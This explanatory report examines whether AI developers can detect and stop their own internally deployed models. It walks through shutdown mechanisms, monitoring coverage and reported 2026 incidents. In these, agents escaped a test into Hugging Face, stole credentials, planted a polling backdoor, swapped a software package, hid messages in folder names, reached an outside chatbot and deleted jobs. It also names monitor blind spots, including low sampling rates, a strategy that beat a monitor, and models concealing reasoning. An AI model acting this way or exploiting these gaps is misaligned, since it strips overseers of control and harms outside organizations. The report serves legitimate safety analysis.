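# Shutdown capacity when the risky AI runs inside its developer's own facility

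## The off-switch argument, and why a developer's own use is a special case

The most capable AI systems, called frontier models, run on specialized chips in large data centers. A model does nothing unless computers are running it, so whoever controls the computers can stop it. The off-switch argument is the claim that AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people end up in control of events, is unlikely because frontier models run only in a few data centers, which humans can switch off.

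In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and into a system belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Shortly afterwards, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, worked on an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a way to suspend or shut them down, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

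The agents in that break-in belonged to OpenAI, which was running them for its own purposes. Critics of the off-switch argument point to cases like this. They note that a developer is the first user of its best models, and often the heaviest, so the switch helps only if the developer notices trouble and then chooses to stop work it wants done.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone defends the off-switch argument at length. It appears in interviews and posts, usually as a reason not to worry, and different people rely on different parts of it. President Trump gives the shortest version, saying that people will always have "a little gear" to stop the machines, as quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

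Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the narrower claim to NBC News that AI systems have not yet reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". He thought the talk of kill switches showed how little some people in the discussion knew about the technology. Giella reports that Gates would rather see lawmakers require monitoring. His position is more careful than it sounds, because he assumes that models can be stopped for now and would put the effort into knowing when something has gone wrong.

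Others argue that companies can choose to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that "we have to shut the labs down" if AI companies really have no way to contain their experiments. He also insisted that these companies have agency and that an executive who thinks a product unsafe can decline to launch it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made a similar argument on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Sacks wrote that companies frightened by their unreleased models should by all means slow down, but should stop pretending that they need anyone's permission. He added that companies have a selfish motive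 for caution, because one whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces massive liability.

The best technical statement of the optimists' case, including its main condition, comes from people who are worried about AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper on what governments would need to stop dangerous AI work, describes shutdown as relatively straightforward technically as long as AI systems stay inside data centers. Shutdown would be much harder once a system had spread widely to other machines, such as personal computers.

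### Six premises

Laid out in full, the argument has six premises, and it needs all of them:

1. A frontier model needs a large cluster, meaning a great many chips linked together in one place.
2. Few such clusters exist, and it is no secret who owns them.
3. The owner is able to cut the model off.
4. Someone with the authority to stop the model learns that something is wrong.
5. That person orders a stop.
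6. The stop takes effect before the damage is beyond repair.

Premises 1 to 3 describe shutdown capacity, the technical and physical ability to stop a model from running. Premise 4 is about noticing a problem. Premise 5 is about the stop decision, in which someone with authority chooses to use that capacity. Premise 6 is about whether all of this happens quickly enough, given what the model is doing in the meantime.

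A stop succeeds only if the capacity to stop the AI exists, someone in authority notices the problem, that person orders a stop, and the stop comes in time. The chance of success is the product of the chances of these four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones went well. With invented values of 0.99, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the result is about 0.44. Making shutdown capacity perfect would add less than half a percentage point, while raising either of the middle two values to 0.9 would bring the result to about 0.56. Nobody has measured the real values, and an optimist may well think that 0.7 is too low for a company watching its own computers. But an argument that the overall chance is high has to address the weaker steps, and remarks about plugs and gears concern only the first.

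The links may also fail together. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper on whether US authorities could cut the electricity to a runaway system, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) list four ways the ordinary means of stopping a model could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that anyone has lost control. A capable system could bring about any of these by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues regard all four happening at once as something an adversarial system would try to arrange, rather than as bad luck.

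### What concentration supports

Premises 1 and 2 rest on good evidence for making models. Developers get more capable systems by spending more on chips, data and power. According to *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, this is why AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centers, whereas the computers of the 1970s were shrinking and spreading out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes most nations and organizations as unable to train or even host a frontier model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China between them hold roughly nine-tenths of the computing capacity behind frontier AI, and no other country has a model among the top fifty.

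Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so many more places could run a given system than could have built it, and those places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. Premises 1 and 2 therefore both weaken as soon as a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, leave the developer's facility.

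For a model that stays on its developer's machines, the first three premises look sound. It is clear who owns the machines, and the owner employs people who can end a job. Axios notes that a strong AI system runs across many computers and that there is no single plug to pull. That makes a shutdown more work, but the owner can still do it.

Concentration helps much less with premises 4 to 6, though it does leave a regulator or company with fewer sites to watch and fewer people to telephone. A complete map of the world's data centers would not show which of them held a model doing something it should not, and there may be no clear sign at all. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside effective control, with control very hard or impossible to regain, and notes that this is fully visible only afterwards,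 once nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down. Before that point there are only possible precursors, such as a model deceiving its testers or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation to hide what it can do. In practice, the person in premise 4 will learn only of possible trouble, which makes the decision in premise 5 much harder than it looks in the list.

### Replies to "just unplug it"

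Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the researcher Oly Sourbut whether they could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In his reply, *Can't we just unplug it?*, he identifies six properties that make any system hard to stop, drawing on pandemics, banks, insurgencies and computer viruses. He leaves aside whether an AI would have a motive to avoid shutdown. Each property bears on a particular part of the off-switch argument.

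Rapidity threatens premise 6, because a system that gains power fast enough will be too powerful to stop by the time anyone can react, even if people have all the access they need. Imperceptibility threatens premise 4, because people may fail to see that a system has become powerful, or may see its power but not that its ends are harmful. Dependence threatens premise 5. Shutting down a large bank or a telephone network hurts everyone who relies on it, and some of them will resist. The other three properties threaten premises 1 to 3, which concern shutdown capacity itself. A robust system has many points of failure, and someone has to find and hit each one. A defended system can strike back or deter people from trying to shut it down. An expansionist system copies itself or grows onto new machines, and Sourbut singles out expansionism because it so often produces the other properties.

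In discussing dependence, Sourbut also asks who "we" are in "we can just unplug it". He addresses the point only briefly and has the whole of society in mind, including people who would gain from a shutdown and people who would lose. When a company uses its own model, "we" is the company's management. This mostly removes the problem of getting many parties to agree, but it introduces a conflict of interest.

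Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superhuman AI at all, answer more bluntly in *Can we just pull the plug?* on the book's website. On premise 5, they argue that it is hard to get companies to turn off data centers that make them money. When AI companies saw models making plans to steal their own weights, which they say happened with some regularity, the companies explained each case away by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived. On premise 4, they argue that an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. On premises 3 and 6, they add that by the time operators noticed an escape, the AI might have code running elsewhere, perhaps in a hostile state's data center or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

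The second and third points are about AI that is smarter than humans, so they do not contradict Gates, who was talking about the systems of 2026. The first is about how companies already behave, so it can be checked, at least in part, against the record. Some of the dismissals that Yudkowsky and Soares complain of were probably fair, since a model that plots a theft in an artificial test has not shown that it could carry one out. Companies also do not dismiss every warning. Axios reports that since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders have had to pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. But the reply does establish that a company can give a reasonable excuse every time and still never stop.

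The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both work, raises a gentler version of the same worry in its essay *Takeover Not Required*. The essay argues that trouble need not look like an attack, because people will willingly hand important systems over to AI and, by default, miss whatever narrow chance they have to take them back. It lists "we will stop it and remove it from control" as a flawed counterargument. If the essay is right, premises 4 and 5 could both fail without any AI hiding anything, because there would be no single day on which stopping seemed called for.

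### Three cases

Much of this literature is about an AI that has escaped. The off-switch argument is strongest when the AI has not escaped, and the outcome then depends on who controls the switch and what they lose by using it.

| Case | Who can stop the model | What stopping costs that party | Premises most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen copy on rented servers | The company that rents out the servers | One customer's rent | 2 and 4: someone has to find the copy |
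| A customer's misuse | The developer, by closing the account | One customer's fees | 4: misuse has to stand out from ordinary use |
| The developer's own use | The developer | The work the model was doing, and perhaps a lead over rivals | 4 and 5 |

In the first case the developer wants its property back, and the server company does not want to host a thief. In the second the developer gives up a little income and avoids blame. Both cases can be difficult because they are hard to discover. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations over several weeks while feeding the firm falsified logs, and the original developer has no operational control over it. Ignorance and lack of access keep the agent running for those weeks, even if nobody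 wants it to continue.

In the first two cases, whoever can stop the model usually gains by doing so, but there are exceptions. A government that stole a model and ran it in its own data center could shut it down but would have strong reasons to keep it running. A developer might hesitate to close a very large customer's account.

In the third case, the developer both holds the switch and profits from the work. Stopping can disrupt very little, if it means ending one run (a single training or testing job), or a great deal, if it means halting everything that depends on the model. A robbed developer or a hacked hospital will raise the alarm, but when a model misbehaves inside its developer's network, the people who find out are usually employees. The liability that Sacks and Huang count on applies here when outsiders get hurt, as Hugging Face did, but it does little about a model that has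 so far harmed nobody outside the company.

### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to set out this concern in full. Written for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, it defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. For the question of who holds the switch, a more useful definition includes any use a developer makes of its own model for research, coding, testing or operations, whether or not the public can use the model too. A developer can keep using its model after releasing it, and may do so with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than any customer gets.

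Companies use their models internally before they release them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. More recently, Anthropic staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They put the usual lead at weeks or months, while Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, put it at months. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more and more of their best systems internal and never release some of them. Because of this lead, a developer's own staff are usually the only people in a position to notice or stop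 a model when it first acquires a dangerous skill. These few figures do not show the lead growing, though "at least six weeks" is only a lower bound.

The amount of work that models do inside their developers' companies has grown much faster than the lead time. Stix and colleagues cited Google, which in 2024 was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. His forecast was too early, but not by much. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026, that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models helped produce the September estimate, and what counts as leading is a matter of judgment, so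 the exact percentage is less reliable than the upward trend.

Stix and colleagues identify three things that set an internal model apart: the system itself, who has access to it and how it is used. Researchers inside a company work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which the company would never sell. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer could grant it. It may be able to read and change the company's code, and conceivably to alter its own training, its own oversight or that of its successors. Access may extend to the whole staff or only to a few executives, and other AI systems may also have it. Uses range from helping an employee with emails to replacing entire teams. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was conjecture in 2025, and no public evidence showed what permissions companies gave their models.

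Their main fear is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company that unknowingly used such a system for AI research would give it computing power and a role in designing the next model, while human researchers checked less of the work as its pace increased. Acharya and Delaney name a more immediate danger, a model that makes rogue copies of itself on the company's own servers. Agents running on a company's computers without human knowledge or permission are called a rogue deployment. This need not involve escape. Every copy could sit in a data center whose owner and address are public, and premises 1 to 3 would still hold.

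The report's discussion of incentives matters most for premise 5. Stix and colleagues argue that a company has good reason to make a model safe before selling it, because its reputation and customers depend on the model's safety, but that these reasons are weaker for internal use. Meanwhile, the rewards of internal use rise. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labor, and a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than any license fee, especially if the company believes that the first to reach human-level AI will take the whole market. On that reasoning, as a model becomes more capable, the company loses more by stopping it, and the model could do more harm if nobody does. The same race also gives companies a motive to keep their best models from the public, which would leave fewer outsiders able to tell them that something is wrong.

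## What a developer can switch off, and what a stop does not undo

A developer that decides to stop its own model has to choose how much to shut down. The options range from ending one agent's task to cutting the power to a building. Broader shutdowns usually need more people and more time, and they stop more work that had nothing wrong with it.

| What stops | Who can act | How fast | What else goes down |
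|---|---|---|---|
| One agent session | A monitor, the user or on-call staff | At once, if a monitor acts by itself | Sometimes nothing, sometimes a harmless task |
| One run | Whoever started it, on-call staff or a monitor | Under a minute with the right software, hours without | Every agent in the run |
| Every run of one type | Security staff | Hours | Tests that measure how dangerous other models are |
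| Every checkpoint of a model family | Security staff, with every team that holds a copy | Days | Research that uses the model, and models built from it |
| A cluster | The infrastructure team | Quick to cut off, slow to rebuild | Other teams' work, perhaps customer services and monitors |
| A whole building | The building's operator | Quick, if backup power goes too | Everything inside |

These speeds are rough and come mostly from OpenAI, which has described its stops in some detail since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

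### From one session to a cluster

Software can already stop a single session. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors for Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities that the company was about to release. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorized. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that reaches the model through another company's software ends. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work. Companies that only rent a model can buy something similar. Axios describes a MuleSoft product that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need.

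Ending a run stops every agent in it, and ending a training run also discards whatever the model has learned since its last checkpoint. Stopping every run of one type is more work, because staff also have to prevent new ones from starting. In July, OpenAI did this with ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Staff ended the active runs, blocked new launches and removed the test from the company's index, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI lost a safety measurement as a result, because it uses ExploitGym to find out how dangerous a model's hacking skills are.

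A model family is harder still to shut down, because a model under development exists as many checkpoints, some of which staff adapt into further models. The model behind most of the break-in should have been an easy case, since OpenAI never meant to release it and only a few staff used it. By 23 July teams had reported all work with that family shut down, yet on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint that had been receiving a little traffic. OpenAI could have stopped that checkpoint at any time, but someone had to know it was running, so shutdown capacity depends on an accurate inventory as well as control of the machines.

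Clusters are shared, sometimes in ways their names don't suggest. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) explains an outage that began when engineers sent a faulty code change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some of the models that serve customers. Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had trouble for about 35. A deliberate shutdown of that cluster would presumably have affected the same customers.

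OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the monitors run on the same cluster as those models, shutting down the cluster stops both. This does harm only if the monitors also watch agents elsewhere.

### Why nobody starts with the power

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, thinks cutting off a single building "could be trivially easy". In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, he explains that it might mean literally pulling a plug or blocking internet access. But most reporting on kill switches in September 2026 concerned models that run in many buildings and so, as Axios noted, have no single red button. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, cites Bloomberg's reporting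 that large models run across data centers built to avoid any single point of failure, and that a company may not control all of them. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) adds that these facilities have backup systems to save their work in an outage, so losing the main power supply may not stop them.

These obstacles matter most for a model that serves the public around the world. An internal model with a few dozen users might run in a single cluster, and cutting the power would then stop it. A command that ends the offending run would still be a better first choice, because it doesn't disrupt customers or other researchers, and it leaves the machines on so that investigators can see what the agents did. A power cut erases anything held only in working memory, and it may require the cooperation of a cloud provider that owns the building. It also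 doesn't stop copies of the model running in other buildings.

Cutting the power becomes attractive when the developer can no longer trust its own software. In July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An agent with that access may be able to interfere with the commands meant to stop it, or start new copies as quickly as staff end the old ones. OpenAI concluded that developers should assume that models may attack "the control environment itself". It responded by wiping the machines it knew the agents had compromised and starting a full rebuild of the cluster, which goes well beyond ending a few runs. Physical shutdown is therefore a reserve for the worst cases, when software controls are least reliable.

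### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Most stops will be software commands, so it matters a great deal who gives the command and when. In August 2026 OpenAI described new procedures based on chain-of-thought monitoring, which automatically reads a model's written reasoning to flag dangerous behavior. When a monitor flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

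The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue. An alert usually shows only that something may be wrong, so most runs would carry on if responders had to prove danger before stopping them. But the two half-hour targets together still allow an agent to work for about an hour after a monitor first flags it.

The rule also leaves the stop decision with people. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in August that unresolved problems would automatically pause the work, but OpenAI's own wording is that the teams "are expected to pause" it. Here is how the main parts stood at the end of that month:

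- **Already in place:** round-the-clock paging and the 30-minute rule. Monitoring was mandatory for all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra it covered any use with tools.
- **Still under development:** tools to find and halt evaluations across the whole company by workload, agent or type of test, and a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

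OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and sets fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal. In August the company instead had an alarm and an instruction to its staff. Other industries have long had autonomous shutdown. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that safety systems at refineries and chemical plants halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions.

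Less than a month later, an incident tested both. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours. The planned system for unanswered pages would not have helped, because a staff member had acknowledged the alert.

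By November OpenAI had a better tool. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes Control Room, a central service that the company has deployed across its research infrastructure. Every job gets an identifying number. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software running the model first checks with Control Room and refuses if the job has been stopped. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI has also connected its monitors to Control Room, and they can stop a job themselves, depending on how serious the problem is.

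The September incident gives some idea of how much this would help. That run continued for about 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first query. With the same alert, responders who used their full half hour and then gave the order through Control Room would have ended it after about 43 minutes. A monitor that gave the order itself would have ended it after about 13 minutes. Most of the improvement comes from making sure that an order works, and most of the remaining delay is the time people take to decide. Stopping a run faster therefore depends mainly on how far OpenAI lets its monitors act alone, and OpenAI will then lose some research to each false alarm.

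Control Room can refuse output only when the software running the model requests permission, so it could not block a rogue deployment that ran copied weights on its own software. OpenAI says that the service has a fail-safe and keeps working even if other systems break down, but an agent with administrator access is a different threat from a breakdown, and the 35-second figure does not apply to it.

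An agent also needs a harness, the program that passes the model its instructions and connects it to tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, points out that a harness can be 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses the first. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That conclusion is too strong for a developer's own facility, where a harness cut off from the network has no other model to call. But the agent in September had reached an outside chatbot, so the developer's ability to stop an agent depends partly on its control of the network.

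### What outlasts the run

Control Room can stop a model from producing more output, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. During the July break-in, an agent placed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a file for new commands every five seconds and carried them out. If OpenAI had stopped all its agents that evening, the program would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it. Anyone else who could write to that file could have taken control of the program.

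Stopping an agent does not cancel the credentials it has stolen, which still work for anyone who holds them. Agents found 14 Hugging Face access tokens exposed on the internet and posted them where other agents could use them. Later they took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code storage and internal messaging. Only the organization that issued a credential can cancel it, so OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found.

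Shutting down an AI does not undo the copies of files it has already made. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and placed some private data in public ones. Deleting a public file does not remove copies that strangers have already made. OpenAI described a milder case that July, in which an internal model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but also submitted them to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That did little harm, but if the results had been dangerous, ending the run would not have made them secret again.

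Some changes that agents make have no effect until a later run triggers them. Agents replaced a trusted software package in OpenAI's internal store with their own version, so that a test machine requesting the original would receive and run theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did, but the replacement would have worked even with every agent switched off. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the same store. Its agents used them to give themselves administrator access again. This did not require the earlier agents to be running or to have planned it.

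Cleaning up is a much bigger job than stopping. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages, and they had only begun the rebuild. A clean-up can also miss the cause. Earlier that month, staff rebuilt the internal store, which happened to erase the agents' message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents built a new board by writing messages in folder names.

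Those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and an unintended route to the internet were available. The company believes this training rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate and for probing the systems around them. If so, the model is the longest-lasting thing a training run leaves behind. Restarting a saved checkpoint brings back the learned behavior unless the developer trains it out or returns to a version from before it appeared. After the September incident, OpenAI announced it would not resume training the model involved.

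## Whether the developer notices

On 20 September, OpenAI's staff knew within about 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot, but ending the run took longer. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during misconfigured security tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company investigated only in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic could have halted the tests on any day in between, but nobody there seems to have known of a reason to.

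A developer can respond to a sign of danger only if a log or monitor records it, someone looks at the record, and that person doesn't mistake it for a glitch. The news must then reach someone with the authority to order a stop, or the AI will keep running.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told a Senate subcommittee that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies therefore rely on AI systems for much of the monitoring of other AI systems, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

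### What the company records

Anthropic's main monitoring system reads records of agents' work after the fact, and it reads some kinds of work much more thoroughly than others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report the company published that month, lists the coverage rates. One monitor reads only what the model writes. When the model reasons at length, this monitor covers every response from the most common agent harnesses, but only 5 percent of other responses that involve tools. A second monitor, which also reads the agent's instructions, covers 25 percent of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02 percent of the rest.

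A monitor that reads only a small sample can still catch a long incident if enough of the steps look suspicious. If three steps do, and the monitors choose what to read at random, the first monitor, at the 5 percent rate, has about a 14 percent chance of reading at least one of them. The second, at the 0.2 percent rate, has about a 0.6 percent chance. According to the blogger, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk (the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" all took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

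Some AI use leaves no record to sample. The same commentary describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could act without asking permission, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake. That is plausible, but the company has no monitoring record to check this against.

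One wrong setting can also disable a whole category of warnings. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that around 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of anything they would have caught. Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It could not do a similar check in the case of the deleted jobs, because it did not have the records.

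OpenAI's monitoring had gaps as well. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that OpenAI's monitors could have covered only about 75 to 94 percent of what its internal agents did when running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that they assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. The researchers also found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the two nonprofits have not verified this.

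### Who looks at it

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company reduces its records to an amount that people can read. The second monitor flags about 1 percent of ordinary internal traffic. Other software then discards 95 percent of those flags and summarizes the rest, and researchers review around 50 records of agents' work a week.

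In Anthropic's own tests, this monitor flagged 97 percent of planted sabotage attempts, in which a model pursued a harmful side task while doing an ordinary job. But it caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy a METR researcher found in three weeks of trying to defeat the system. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to find and exploit such weaknesses without help, so the 97 percent is best read as the catch rate for sabotage that does not exploit them.

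The software that filters the monitor's flags drops some that should get through. Anthropic inserted five records from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and the software passed on four. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 percent to nearly 100 percent. The company also adjusts the filters regularly without measuring how this affects the catch rate. In real use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both cases, but the software passed on neither, probably because it concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behavior.

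A hypothetical example shows why the filter has to be so strict. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous. The monitor flags about 1,000 harmless ones, and the filter cuts these to about 50. If the two test results carry over, there is about a 78 percent chance that the monitor will flag the dangerous exchange and the filter will keep it. A researcher then has to pick it out from 50 false alarms. Loosening the filter would catch more dangerous exchanges but add hundreds of false alarms.

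Anthropic's answer to missed attacks is that a model that attacks at all will probably attack more than once. This is the best argument for expecting the developer to notice. If a model has many opportunities and takes each with the same small probability, independently of the others, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37 percent, whatever that probability is. So the model will more likely than not either never attack or attack at least twice. If each attempt has a 78 percent chance of discovery, two attempts give a 95 percent chance that at least one is discovered.

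This monitoring works only if the misses are independent. An agent that works where nobody keeps logs, or that knows a reliable weakness in the monitoring, will escape notice the tenth time as easily as the first. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks in which the model changes its own weights or instructions so that it won't attack again. If the company discovers only the second attempt, the first has already succeeded, so Anthropic counts this monitoring as a defense against harms it can recover from.

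### How people read it

A person looking at the right record can still misjudge it. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The mistake is easy to make when most warnings are false, and the company is tightening its criteria for dismissing them.

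Anthropic's three breaches show that a company can know the facts of an incident and still be unsure what they mean. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the critic Nathan Calvin's point that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the breaches were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that explanation. By the end of August the company blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models as well: the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. If a misconfigured test is the whole explanation, the company can fix the test and carry on, but a fault in the model is a reason to stop using the model.

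Newer models may be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic worries that its models may recognize tests more often than researchers can tell, and may understand how they are monitored better than the company believes.

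Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI before he resigned, predicts in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that companies which automate their research will have hundreds of times more agents than took part in the Hugging Face break-in. He expects people to then lose much of their ability to judge for themselves what is happening and to need explanations written by AI systems. Anthropic's staff still investigate incidents mostly themselves.

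A developer can also misjudge how capable a model has become. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and to extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

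### Who hears about it

In April, Anthropic described a fairly informal process for the last step. Staff report strange behavior on the company's internal Slack, and colleagues weigh how much effort an investigation deserves. Major problems tend to get a dedicated team, while rarer failures with no clear path to a serious incident are less likely to get an investigation. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but the first sign of a rogue deployment might look exactly like one of these rarer failures. Anthropic had not evaluated how well the investigations work. It expected them to catch blatant misbehavior and was less sure about subtler kinds. It was also reassured that staff do most of this work themselves and partly in person, which would make it hard for an AI to interfere.

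Under OpenAI's more formal paging rule, a severe alert goes at any hour to people who are expected to pause the work. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier (an automatic filter) that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. For this narrow class of events, stopping the task no longer depends on someone checking the record, reading it correctly and passing it on, but the classifier still has to recognize the event.

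METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent investigators could correct a company's misreading of an incident, but only if the company had recorded it.

### METR's assessment of four companies

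METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside assessment of these risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI work was progressing. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

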